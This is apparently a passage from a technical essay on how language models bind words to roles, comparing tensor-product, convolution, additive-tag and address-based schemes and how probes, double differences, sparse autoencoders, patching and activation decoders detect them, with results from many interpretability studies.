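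An auditor who shows that a model composes its pairs for sentences about spies and poets therefore can't assume that it does so for facts about itself or its users. Conversations with a chatbot may come close to Li and Webb's extreme condition, since the user nearly always asks and the model nearly always helps. A model could learn to answer correctly in typical conversations by associating each party with its usual role. Its answers would differ from those of a model that composes its pairs only if the parties swapped roles, for example if the user were helping the model.

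## How to tell the schemes apart from activations

A close tensor-product fit doesn't identify the binding scheme, because summed tags, circular convolution and atomic pair features are all special cases of the formula that DISCOVER fits. Accurate probes don't identify it either. Lee and colleagues derived a direction for each combination of a square and a state from a tensor-product decoder for the Othello network, and these directions matched ordinary linear probes almost perfectly. But the decoder's role vectors had length 64, one entry for each square, which is enough to reproduce any set of separate directions. The activations therefore fit both a tensor product and a set of separate directions, one for each combination.

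Other measurements can separate most of the schemes. A sensible first step is to check whether a vector contains any binding information, since otherwise it has no code to identify.

### Does the vector contain any binding information?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. They describe a scene with two lists. The feature code F lists the features present, such as red, blue, circle and square, and the object code O lists the combinations present, such as a red circle. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before one looks at the network's vector Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The binding information in Z is the difference,

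H(O) − H(O | Z).

Some of this comes from the features alone, since a scene without red can't contain a red circle. To remove that part, Huang and colleagues subtract the information that Z contains about the features:

[H(O) − H(O | Z)] − [H(F) − H(F | Z)].

Suppose a text is either "Alice distrusts Bob" or "Bob distrusts Alice", with equal probability. Both sentences have the same words, so the only uncertainty is who distrusts whom, which is one bit. A vector of summed tags is (2, 2) for both sentences, so it doesn't contain that bit. Tensor products, circular convolution and atomic pair features all preserve it. If the network keeps its items at separate tokens, the vectors may contain the bit only when taken together.

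Researchers have to estimate the remaining uncertainty, H(O | Z), by training a probe to predict the objects. The probe's average error in bits can't be lower than the true H(O | Z), so a weak probe makes the binding information look smaller than it is.

Huang and colleagues applied this to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, with images of 18 coloured shapes. Once the features are known, 32.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects remain. The network has a summary token, whose vector represents the whole image, and a token for each patch.

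| Vectors | Probe | Binding information beyond features | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The summary token contains less than half of the binding information, while the patches contain nearly all of it. The attention probe, which searches the patches for each object, almost always gave the most weight to the patch where the object was.

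The linear probe's result is understated because Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information found by a quadratic probe from the result of every probe on the summary token. Subtracting the feature information that the linear probe itself found would give about 3.1 bits, or 9%. The gap between the linear and quadratic probes is still large, which is evidence against a code in which each object adds its own independent direction to the summary vector, such as an uncompressed tensor product of colour and shape or a code with atomic pair features. A linear probe should read the objects well from such a code.

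The network might instead bind each colour and each shape to its place. A probe could then detect a red circle by checking whether "red" and "circle" share a place, which requires multiplying one part of the vector by another. Huang and colleagues found that a quadratic probe of roughly this form, which multiplies a projection for the colour by a projection for the shape, did nearly as well as an unrestricted one. They also point out that earlier studies in which CLIP seemed to treat images as bags of features mainly used linear probes. When the summary included an average of the patches, CLIP had 47.7% of the binding information on a similar set of images, and 56.4% at a higher image resolution.

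The main danger is that a powerful probe may compute the binding itself. Huang and colleagues prove that a layer can't contain more binding information than the layers before it, so the raw image has at least as much as any vector in the network. Likewise, the words of a sentence, in order, already determine who distrusts whom. So a high score for all of a language model's tokens together would mean little, but a high score for one vector shows that the network has brought the information together there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even this doesn't show that the network uses the information.

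No one seems to have published measurements in bits for language models, but the decoders that McCoy and colleagues trained on the vectors at full stops provide similar evidence. For simple sentences, the decoders reconstructed the right word order every time, in every model and layer tested, so those vectors contain binding information.

### The double difference

Suppose that a vector does contain binding information. To find out how it combines a filler with a role, one can change each separately and then both together. Let h(a, 1) be the vector for filler a in role 1. The double difference is

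D = h(a, 1) − h(a, 2) − h(b, 1) + h(b, 2).

It measures whether moving Alice from agent to patient changes the vector in the same way as moving Bob. With added tags, h(a, 1) is a + r₁, and every term cancels. With a tensor product,

D = a ⊗ r₁ − a ⊗ r₂ − b ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ = (a − b) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂),

which is the difference between the fillers times the difference between the roles. Circular convolution gives the same expression with ⊛ in place of ⊗. Atomic pair features can give any vector at all. These are the results for the vectors used in the earlier hand calculations:

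| Code | Alice as agent | Alice as patient | Bob as agent | Bob as patient | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added tags | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Tensor product | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Circular convolution | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Atomic pair features | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (−1, 2) | (2, −2) | (6, −7) |

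A real sentence has to fill both the agent and patient roles, but a third person, Carol, can fill the role that Alice or Bob leaves open. We can take the vector for "Alice distrusts Carol", subtract those for "Carol distrusts Alice" and "Bob distrusts Carol", and add the one for "Carol distrusts Bob". Carol appears as agent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and likewise as patient, so her contributions cancel in any code that adds up a fixed vector for each person-role pair.

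The meaning of a zero double difference depends on where the vector comes from. At an item's own token, a zero fits a binding tag. At a full stop whose vector holds the whole sentence, it would mean that each pair is a sum of tags, and such a vector can't record who distrusts whom. If the full stops that McCoy and colleagues decoded store sums of pairs, their double differences can't all be zero.

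A non-zero result rules out purely additive tags, but it doesn't distinguish between atomic pairs and codes built from parts, because a suitable linear map can turn the product of differences into any single vector. Distinguishing them requires testing whether some pairs can be predicted from others, as the experiments with withheld pairs did.

Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the double difference was zero when they used one average difference between tags for many countries. Their swaps would probably have failed if the tags had varied much between countries in a way that affected the model's output. Bogdan and Lindsey, by contrast, found that the direction for a brave current character was almost unrelated to the direction for a brave previous one. The double difference is the difference between those two directions, so if they are equally long and perpendicular, it is about 1.4 times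 as long as either.

Dai and colleagues found a grid of entities and relations that looks additive, but they located it by regression on the two indices, which tends to find directions that vary with each index separately. The network could also store a joint code in other directions, and checking for one would require computing D from the whole vector.

### The averaged version on language models

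With many fillers and roles, it is better to average the double difference over all the alternatives. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, does this by splitting each vector into an overall mean, a part for the filler, a part for the role and an interaction, which is what the other parts can't explain. The interaction is the averaged double difference. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies this split to tasks and tokens and reports the interaction's share of the variance that the full model explains. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) similarly measures how much of the residual stream a sum of two terms leaves unexplained.

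A scheme can be a tensor product even if the interaction accounts for only a small share of the variation between codes. In the table above, the interaction accounts for all of the variation between the four codes under circular convolution, but only a third under the tensor product. Averaged over both roles, Alice's tensor product still differs from Bob's, and this difference looks like an ordinary direction for Alice. An interaction of zero has a clear meaning, but the size of a nonzero share depends on the particular vectors, so it can't identify the scheme.

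Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B and six other open models. A typical prompt says that a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to complete. The answer is July. They varied the three months independently and split the vector at the last token into parts for each month, each pair of months and all three.

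In Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction between the first two months was largest at layer 15, where the vector has to represent a gap of two months. Removing this interaction in layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, the model depended instead on the interaction among all three months, which reflects the answer. Keeping only this three-month interaction and the overall mean improved accuracy.

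The other two pairs of months also had clearly structured interactions, but removing them had little effect. A non-zero double difference can therefore come from information that the model doesn't use. It can also come from computation rather than binding. For example, the gap between January and March is computed from the two months and doesn't record which month fills which role. Similarly, a vector for "Alice distrusts Bob" might contain a feature for surprising news about Alice, which would add to D however the network binds its roles. These experiments used cyclic sequences such as months and hours, and the same test has not yet been done on agents and patients.

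### Noise and normalisation

Even with perfectly additive tags, the measured double difference D is never exactly zero. Suppose that differences in wording add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 4,096 entries. With four such vectors, noise alone gives D a length of about 13. Averaging 100 prompts for each combination reduces this to about 1.3. Another option is to compute D twice, from separate sets of prompts, and take the inner product of the two results. The independent noise cancels on average, so the inner product estimates the squared length of the true D.

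Normalisation causes a systematic error. Before a layer processes a vector, many transformers divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the example with added tags, this turns (2, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 2) into (0, 1.41), but leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The double difference becomes

(1.41, 0) − (1, 1) − (1, 1) + (0, 1.41) = (−0.59, −0.59),

although the underlying code is purely additive. Measuring the residual stream before normalisation avoids this particular error. Earlier layers have themselves processed normalised vectors, however, so some small interactions are likely in any transformer.

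Rescaling each entry by a fixed amount is harmless because a double difference of zero stays zero. McCoy and colleagues subtracted each entry's mean and divided by its standard deviation, using the same values for every input. They did this because a few very large "rogue" entries can dominate a model's vectors while having little effect on its behaviour.

A D near zero can also be misleading. Under a tensor product, the length of D is proportional to the distance between the two role vectors, so similar roles give a small D even though the network binds by multiplication. One should therefore compare D with the change from swapping only the filler or only the role.

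### Separating convolution from other compressed products

Circular convolution and a learned compression of the tensor product both give a product of differences. But a change of basis, the Fourier transform, turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication, and most other ways of compressing a tensor product have no basis that does this. Nobody seems to have published a test of this property on a language model, but linear algebra shows how one could work.

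For a fixed role, binding multiplies the filler by a matrix. If one basis turns all of these matrix multiplications into entry-by-entry multiplication, their order doesn't matter, just as multiplying a number by 3 and then 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then 3.

Under circular convolution, binding a filler to the agent role, (1, 0), leaves it unchanged, and binding it to the patient role, (0, 1), swaps its two entries. Suppose a third role, recipient, has the vector (2, 1). Binding Alice, (1, 0), to patient gives (0, 1), and binding the result to recipient gives (1, 2). Binding Alice to recipient first gives (2, 1), and binding that to patient also gives (1, 2), so the order makes no difference.

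Suppose a network has learned a different operation for the recipient, which doubles the second entry. Applying patient and then recipient turns Alice into (0, 1) and then (0, 2). Applying recipient and then patient leaves Alice at (1, 0) and then gives (0, 1). The results differ, so no change of basis can turn all three operations into entry-by-entry multiplication.

To run this test on a real network, one would estimate a matrix for each role from many fillers. Nobody knows in advance which basis the network uses for fillers, so one role has to serve as the reference. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the matrices for three roles, M₂M₁⁻¹ and M₃M₁⁻¹ should commute.

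With only two roles, a single matrix remains, M₂M₁⁻¹. Almost any single matrix becomes entry-by-entry multiplication in a suitable basis if we allow complex numbers. The agent and patient roles alone are therefore never enough to tell the schemes apart.

Having more than two roles may still not be enough to tell the schemes apart if the network has many spare dimensions. If the filler vectors span 50 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, for example, four roles need at most 200 dimensions, so each role could have its own set. The matrices then can't be compared, and a sufficiently long convolution could reproduce the code anyway, as it could with the ten digits and six positions in the reversal experiment. The test is informative only when many roles have to share dimensions. The Python task might qualify, since its best role scheme had more roles than GPT-OSS-20b's vectors have entries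 (2,880).

Roles with similar effects can also appear to commute by accident. If two matrices each differ from the identity by about 10%, changing their order alters the result by only about 1%, whatever scheme the network uses. Auditors should therefore subtract the identity from each matrix before testing whether order matters, and compare the result with that for random matrices of the same size.

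Even a clear pass would not single out circular convolution, because entry-by-entry multiplication passes too. The multipliers in the new basis can help distinguish the two. They are all real numbers for entry-by-entry multiplication of real vectors, whereas circular convolution usually produces pairs of complex numbers, which act as rotations.

The nearest published measurement is by Arora and colleagues, who applied a Fourier transform to the interaction between two months. If the interaction depends only on the gap between the months, just 11 of its 121 frequency combinations can be non-zero. A random interaction would have 9% of its strength in those 11, while the measured interactions had far more. But they applied the transform across the sequence of months, not across the entries of the model's vectors. A model with an unrelated direction for each possible gap would also have its strength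 in those 11 combinations, so the result doesn't show that the model uses circular convolution.

### Editing one token, all tokens or attention

In address-based binding, part of the information lies in which token holds which item, so no measurement on a single vector can establish that a network uses this scheme. Establishing that requires editing the network in different places and comparing the effects on its answer.

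If the model fetches Bob from his own token, changing that token's content should change the answer, and changing its address or the query used to find it should make the model fetch someone else. If the model instead reads a code for the whole sentence at the full stop, editing the activation there should be enough to change the answer, and preventing later tokens from attending to "Bob" should have little effect. When a model keeps several records, an edit may work reliably only if it changes all of them, as with the edits to sentence structure in GPT-OSS-20b.

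Researchers have run many tests of this kind on language models, including the experiments on lookbacks and on lists of up to 20 groups. The study of short programs by Wu and colleagues is a good template for such tests, because they edited the residual stream and then intervened on individual attention heads. They found that the first step along a chain of variables depended mainly on one head in layer 6 and, to a lesser extent, on another in layer 7.

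The double difference can also be applied to two edits, by subtracting the effect of each edit alone from the effect of both together. For the changes that Oh and Demberg made to queries and keys, simple matching predicts a strongly negative result. The result from their figures is −4.86 for Gemma-2 9B, as predicted, but 0.83 for Llama-3.2 3B.

Such interactions also complicate the comparison between editing one token and editing all of them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) separates the effect that passes through the edited component from the effect that bypasses it. These add up to the total effect if one of them is absent or if the rest of the network combines them additively, but components such as normalisation generally prevent this. Suppose that editing Bob's token raises the score of the predicted answer by 1, editing all the other tokens also raises it by 1, and doing both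 raises it by 6. Editing Bob's token then adds 1 if the other tokens keep their original vectors, but 5 if they have already been edited. A researcher who edited only Bob's token would underestimate how much the model relies on it.

An edit can also fail because the model recovers the information it removed. When Arora and colleagues replaced the last token's vector before about layer 15 with little more than an average over all prompts, the model still recovered much of its accuracy, presumably by reading the months again from their own tokens. Conversely, an edit to one token can change the vectors of later tokens as the model recomputes them, which makes a local edit look more powerful than it is. Feng and Steinhardt avoided this by holding the later vectors fixed.

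### What each scheme predicts

The predictions below assume noise-free measurements and the right choice of fillers and roles. The last row shows how far researchers have taken each test with language models.

| Scheme | Binding information in one vector | Double difference | Entry-by-entry multiplication in some basis, for three or more roles that share dimensions | Edits that change the pairing |
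|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags summed in one vector | None | Zero | Does not apply | None |
| Tags on separate tokens | Little or none | Zero | Does not apply | Tags at the items' own tokens |
| Tensor product with a learned compression | Yes | Product of differences | Usually not | Every vector that holds a copy of the code |
| Circular convolution | Yes, but retrieval is noisy | Product of differences | Yes | Every vector that holds a copy of the code |
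| Atomic pair features | Yes | Any vector, with no regularity across withheld pairs | Does not apply | Every vector that holds a copy of the feature |
| Address-based binding | At most the item's own pair | Zero if the address is an added tag, otherwise open | Does not apply | The item's address or the query that searches for it |
| *Evidence from language models* | Decoders for full stops, but no measurements in bits | Averaged version for months and similar sequences | None published | Many experiments |

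## What probes, sparse autoencoders and patching detect under each scheme

Most auditors start work without knowing which binding scheme the model uses. That scheme partly determines what they find when they train a probe, look through the features of a sparse autoencoder or patch an activation.

### Probes

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. The vectors from the earlier hand calculations show when such a probe can tell the two sentences about Alice and Bob apart:

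| Scheme | Alice distrusts Bob | Bob distrusts Alice | Weights that work | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags summed in one vector | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | None | |
| Tags on separate tokens, read at "Alice" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Tensor product | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Circular convolution | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| Atomic pair features | (5, −1) | (−1, 6) | (1, 0) | 5 and −1 |

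If the address is a role tag, address-based binding gives the same result as tags on separate tokens. If the address is something else, such as order of mention, a probe at "Alice" may detect the address without revealing her role.

A successful probe therefore rules out only summed tags. The schemes differ more in how far a probe generalizes to new cases. Atomic pair features need a separately trained probe for each pair. Under a tensor product, however, anyone who knows Carol's vector and the unbinding vector for the agent role can compute the probe for "Carol as agent" without training it.

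Zhang and McCoy derived probes in this way from tensor products that they had fitted to a network's vectors. If h = W · vec(T) + b is the network's vector, the derivation has three steps:

1. Subtract b and multiply by W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, to recover the tensor product T.
2. Multiply T by the unbinding vector u for the role, which gives an estimate of the filler.
3. Take the inner product of this estimate with every known filler vector and choose the filler with the highest score.

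Each step is linear, so together they form a single linear probe with weights F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺, where the rows of F are the filler vectors and I is the identity matrix.

In the two-person example, let W be the identity and b be zero. The probe for "Alice as agent" is then Alice's vector times the agent's unbinding vector, or (1, 0, 0, 0). If the patient role is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example with overlapping roles, the probe becomes (1, −0.75, 0, 0). It gives 1 for "Alice distrusts Bob" and 0 for "Bob distrusts Alice". But the network still adds (1, 0, 0, 0) to its vector when Alice is the agent. So the best direction for reading a pair can differ from the one the network uses to write it, and an auditor who steers a model along a probe's weights may push it in the wrong direction.

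The first step is the least secure. In the experiments with number sequences, W compressed 4,096 products into as few as 256 numbers, so it has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy used a regularised inverse, which damps the directions that W nearly erases, and found that the amount of damping was crucial. They suggest that the real tensor products may occupy only a small part of the available space, but say they have no principled explanation of why the inversion works.

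The test sentences for the derived probes, such as "the actor will see the chef", used 77 occupations and five verbs. On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a text into a single vector for search, the trained and derived probes were both at least 99.8% accurate for the subject, verb and object. On ModernBERT, another model of this kind, the derived probes were 90 to 98% accurate and the trained ones 96 to 100%. A probe that could detect which nouns were present but not their roles would identify the subject correctly only about half the time, so these vectors contain binding information.

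These results don't show that the network composes its word-role pairs from parts. The fit used filler vectors of at least 128 entries for only 82 words, and role vectors of four entries for three roles, which is enough freedom to give every pair an unrelated code. In a separate, more informative test on the sentence-embedding models, Zhang and McCoy left out of the fit all sentences with any of seven nouns as subject or any of seven others as object. The fit explained 95% of the variance in sentences with the withheld pairs, compared with 97% in other new sentences.

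### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels for the pairs. If a vector is a sum of tensor products, convolutions or atomic pair features, each pair adds a fixed vector to the sum, and an ideal autoencoder would learn one feature for each pair. Its list of features would therefore look the same under all three schemes. If the network sums its tags in one vector, the features for Alice, Bob, agent and patient would all be active for both sentences. If the tags are on separate tokens, the autoencoder could show the Alice and agent features active together at one token and the Bob and patient features at another.

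If a network represents an ordered pair (x, y) as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix, a sparse autoencoder will probably find two directions for "toxic", v for the first position and Av for the second, without showing that they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call these separate directions for one concept in different roles echo features. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their duplicates.

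Multiplicative codes could make the problem much worse. They allow a separate feature for every possible pair of concepts, and Wattenberg and Viégas argue that some pairs will be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get a feature while "inspiring architecture" is not. If a network instead uses tags that are effectively random and only have to differ from one another within a text, no tag recurs often enough to become a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural, and the evidence that tags follow order of mention makes random tags less likely.

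### Constructed and discovered features

Zhang and McCoy also derived an autoencoder from their fitted tensor products. The feature for a filler f in a role with unbinding vector u has the weights

d = (W⁺)ᵀ(u ⊗ f),

and its activation is d · (h − b), with negative values set to zero. This is the score that the derived probe would give that filler. They built one feature for each of the 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, and compared the result with ordinary autoencoders trained on the same vectors.

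The quality score in the table is the probability that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its pair than on a random sentence without it, with ties counting as half. For the ordinary autoencoders, each feature's pair is the one it tracked best. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained.

| Model | Ordinary: reconstruction | Ordinary: quality | Constructed: reconstruction | Constructed: quality |
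|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 72.5% | 0.93 | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 92.6% | 0.97 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 80.8% | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94.1% | 0.99 | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 94.0% | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 97.9% | 0.98 | 99.9% |

The quality score hardly tests binding, though. A feature that is active whenever "actor" appears, whether as subject or object, ignores roles completely but still scores about 99.4% as a detector of "actor as subject". It goes wrong only on sentences where "actor" is the object but not the subject. These are one in 77 of the sentences it should reject, and they count as ties. The low scores of the ordinary autoencoders must therefore mostly reflect features that don't track any one word cleanly. The accuracy of the probes, which use the same weights as the constructed features, is better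 evidence that those features distinguish roles.

The score is also an average over features, so a pair with no feature doesn't lower it. For the three language models, the researchers chose the ordinary autoencoder with the best quality on labelled sentences. An auditor looking for unknown features would have no labels on which to base that choice.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a less encouraging result from a two-layer transformer without the usual components that process each position separately. The model was trained on facts that link an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Alice lives in Paris". *Investigating Relational Composition*, a team member's account of what is evidently the same experiment, reports that each text listed five to eight facts, then named a relation and an entity, and that the model supplied the value with perfect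 accuracy.

At the comma after each fact, one attention head in the first layer writes an address for the entity and relation, and another writes the value. The second layer finds the comma whose address matches the question. Linear probes identified the entity-relation pair with 100% accuracy. The researchers averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 pairs and tried to predict them with

address = overall mean + entity vector + relation vector.

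This explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, so the address is a sum of two tags and no pair has its own direction.

The researchers then trained autoencoders with 1,024 features, about eight of them active at a time. These explained more than 99% of the variance, and the model still did its task perfectly when it ran on the reconstructions. For each entity, relation, pair and value, the researchers found the best single feature and computed its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active exactly when it should be. In the residual stream, the average score was 0.958 for values but only 0.195 for entity-relation pairs. Where the address was still separate from the value, the average was 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations.

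The low score for pairs is expected from an additive code. A probe can detect a pair that has no direction of its own, because the right entity and the right relation together give the highest total. In the table of probes above, the weights (1, 0, 1, 0) give 2 for Alice's vector with the agent tag and only 1 if either the person or the tag is wrong. An autoencoder does not need features for pairs, since separate features for entities and relations describe the same vectors with a much smaller dictionary. If there are 100 entities and 10 relations, as the 1,000 pairs suggest, a feature that detects one entity perfectly would be right about any particular pair with that entity one time in ten. Its F1 score for that pair would be 0.18, close to the measured 0.195.

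The scores for entities and relations are more worrying, because the autoencoder didn't isolate them cleanly even though they are real parts of the code. This may be because it could use about eight features to describe a sum of two vectors, so training did little to push it towards exactly one feature per vector.

The workshop result is compatible with Zhang and McCoy's. They supplied the list of pairs and calculated a feature for each, whereas the workshop autoencoders had to discover the parts from the activations. The two studies also took their vectors from different places, since a full stop combines several pairs and each comma in the toy model has only one address. An auditor usually faces the harder task of discovering the parts, because the pair that matters may be one that nobody thought to list.

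### Telling the autoencoder what to find

One remedy is to reserve features for known concepts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on facts about 1,000 invented people and trained an autoencoder on its activations in two stages. The autoencoder first learned only to reconstruct the activations. Labelled examples then taught it to use one reserved feature for each of six relations, such as birth city, while 10,000 other features remained free to represent everything else. Turning off the feature for one relation and turning on another changed the model's answer as intended in up to 94.8% of cases.

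These features represent only relations. "Birth city" is active for a question about anyone's birthplace, so it doesn't identify the person. One could instead train a separate feature for each pair, such as "user as deceiver" and "model as deceiver", but that would require labelled examples of each. Yang, Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the neat match between features and concepts comes from the training labels and need not reflect how the model organises the information. A feature labelled "model as deceiver" could similarly combine evidence from two unrelated parts of a vector.

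### Patching

Copying a whole vector from one run to another moves everything in it, whichever binding scheme the model uses. If the vector at the full stop of "Alice distrusts Bob" holds a tensor product, a convolution or atomic pair features that the model uses, replacing it with the one from "Bob distrusts Alice" should reverse the model's answer about who distrusts whom. A reversal would show where the information is, but not which of these three forms it takes. With summed tags, the two vectors are identical, so the answer stays the same.

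Patching can give confusing results when tags or addresses are on separate tokens. Suppose an auditor copies only Bob's vector from "Bob distrusts Alice" into "Alice distrusts Bob". The tokens now hold (1, 0, 1, 0) for Alice and (0, 1, 1, 0) for Bob. Both have the agent tag and neither has the patient tag, so a search for the agent will match both.

The workshop experiment produced this kind of conflict. When the researchers copied the correct fact's address to the comma of another fact, the model did not clearly favour either value. When they also corrupted the original address, it clearly favoured the other value. The original value went from scoring 24.46 higher than the other to scoring 24.49 lower. An auditor who made only the first edit might have concluded that the address had a weak effect, when it fully determined the answer.

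Edits along particular directions reveal more about the code. The grid that Dai and colleagues mapped is an example, because moving an attribute's vector within one plane was enough to change which question it answered. Zhang and McCoy tried to explain ordinary patching in these terms. They gave three language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", to which the right continuation is "linguist". In a second prompt, an actor takes the linguist's place. Instead of copying a vector from one run to the other, Zhang and McCoy calculated the vector for one prompt from the vector for the other, by exchanging the contributions of the two subjects:

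change = W · vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject).

They measured how far patching each layer and token position moved the model towards the other prompt's answer. The two methods gave almost identical results, with correlations of at least 0.9998 and average differences of about 0.001 or less. Both showed the information moving from the subject's token in early layers to the last token in late ones.

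In this experiment, Zhang and McCoy report a comparison only with standard patching, and not with patches that use a random vector, the wrong role or a rival code. The test is also much easier than it looks, because only the subject varies. With added tags, the change would be (f_linguist + r_subject) − (f_actor + r_subject), and the role cancels. With atomic pair features, it would be the difference between two unrelated vectors. Any method that predicts the average effect of replacing "actor" with "linguist" should therefore do well, even if it doesn't represent roles.

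A stricter test would swap the subject and object, turning "the linguist will see the actor" into "the actor will see the linguist". The words stay the same, so a formula without roles predicts no change. The edits by McCoy and colleagues that moved adjectives between nouns in GPT-OSS-20b were closer to this test and are better evidence that models use roles.

Wattenberg and Viégas give another reason to check probes by intervention. In their example, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so toxic content appears as v if it is in the current word and as Av if it is in the previous one. The last word of a prompt is usually harmless, so an auditor who trains a probe there will find only Av. The probe may predict toxic output well, but subtracting Av would leave v untouched at the toxic words. The best edit might subtract both, in proportions that the auditor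 would have to find by experiment.

### Order stored as size

All of these tools look for directions, but some networks store roles in another way. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, gave each token the same direction at every position and encoded the position in the vector's length.

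A small example shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and multiply the first name in a list by 1 and the second by 0.1. The four possible lists are:

| List | Code |
|---|---|
| Alice, Alice | (1.1, 0) |
| Alice, Bob | (1, 0.1) |
| Bob, Alice | (0.1, 1) |
| Bob, Bob | (0, 1.1) |

The codes lie on a straight line, along which the second name alternates between Alice and Bob. A linear score can only rise or fall steadily along a line, so no linear probe can read the second name. But the code can be read in two steps. In (1, 0.1), the first entry is larger, so Alice comes first. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), so Bob comes second. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because one has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

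In the two smallest networks, replacing a token by swapping linear subspaces worked at most 1% of the time, while adding the difference between two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position, worked 83 to 87% of the time. In the 64-unit network, linear probes failed to read the sequence, as did nonlinear probes that had to predict all the tokens at once. A probe that removed each token before reading the next was almost perfect.

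Onion codes still fit the tensor-product formula. Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, but those in the example have a single entry each, 1 and 0.1, so they are not independent. A fit can then reproduce the network's vectors even though no linear probe can read them. Something similar may explain a result in Zhang and McCoy's work. For a gated recurrent network that reversed lists of six numbers perfectly, the fitted vectors worked 99.96% of the time, but a trained linear probe could identify the first number only 59% of the time, and the derived probe did no better. The probes did worst on the numbers that the network writes last, as expected with an onion code.

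Csordás and colleagues' larger networks, with 512 and 1,024 units, used separate linear subspaces for the positions. Onion codes also suit only tasks in which the network reads a list in a fixed order. But *Order by Scale* (2025) found a related code in a small attention-only transformer. The transformer recorded the order of two items by their relative weights in a sum. Large language models have far more features than dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues think these models may face similar pressure to compress, although nobody has shown that they use such a code.

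Autoencoders can detect codes like this if researchers measure how active a feature is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, one feature's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the toy transformer attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling that feature swapped the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active. An auditor who recorded only whether the feature was on or off would have missed the order of the items.

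### Decoders that answer in words

Some newer tools describe activations in sentences, which can state who did what. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained copies of four language models, including Llama-3.3-70B, on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead trained models in pairs. One model turns an activation into a short text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

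These descriptions of activations have been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data that explained the behaviour. The descriptions linked the property of being a native Russian speaker to the right party, but the user was the only plausible candidate.

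Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these decoders can tell "Alice distrusts Bob" from "Bob distrusts Alice", and there is reason to think they may not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions got themes right more often than specifics, and sometimes included people the text didn't mention. A description could therefore identify the theme of distrust but reverse the two people. When the researchers turned their describing models into question-answering ones, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by about 10 percentage points.

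*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) comes closest to a binding test. It trained a Llama model on profiles of people after shuffling attributes such as country and favourite food, then used decoders to read those attributes from the model's activations. One decoder named the original country in 94% of cases, although the model had learned the shuffled one. The answer apparently came from the decoder's own learned associations between attributes. A decoder that relies on such associations might report that the scammer deceives the user, whatever the activation contains.

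Decoders can also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a decoder vectors made by adding some word vectors and subtracting another, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one, so they often omitted a word's role in the sum.

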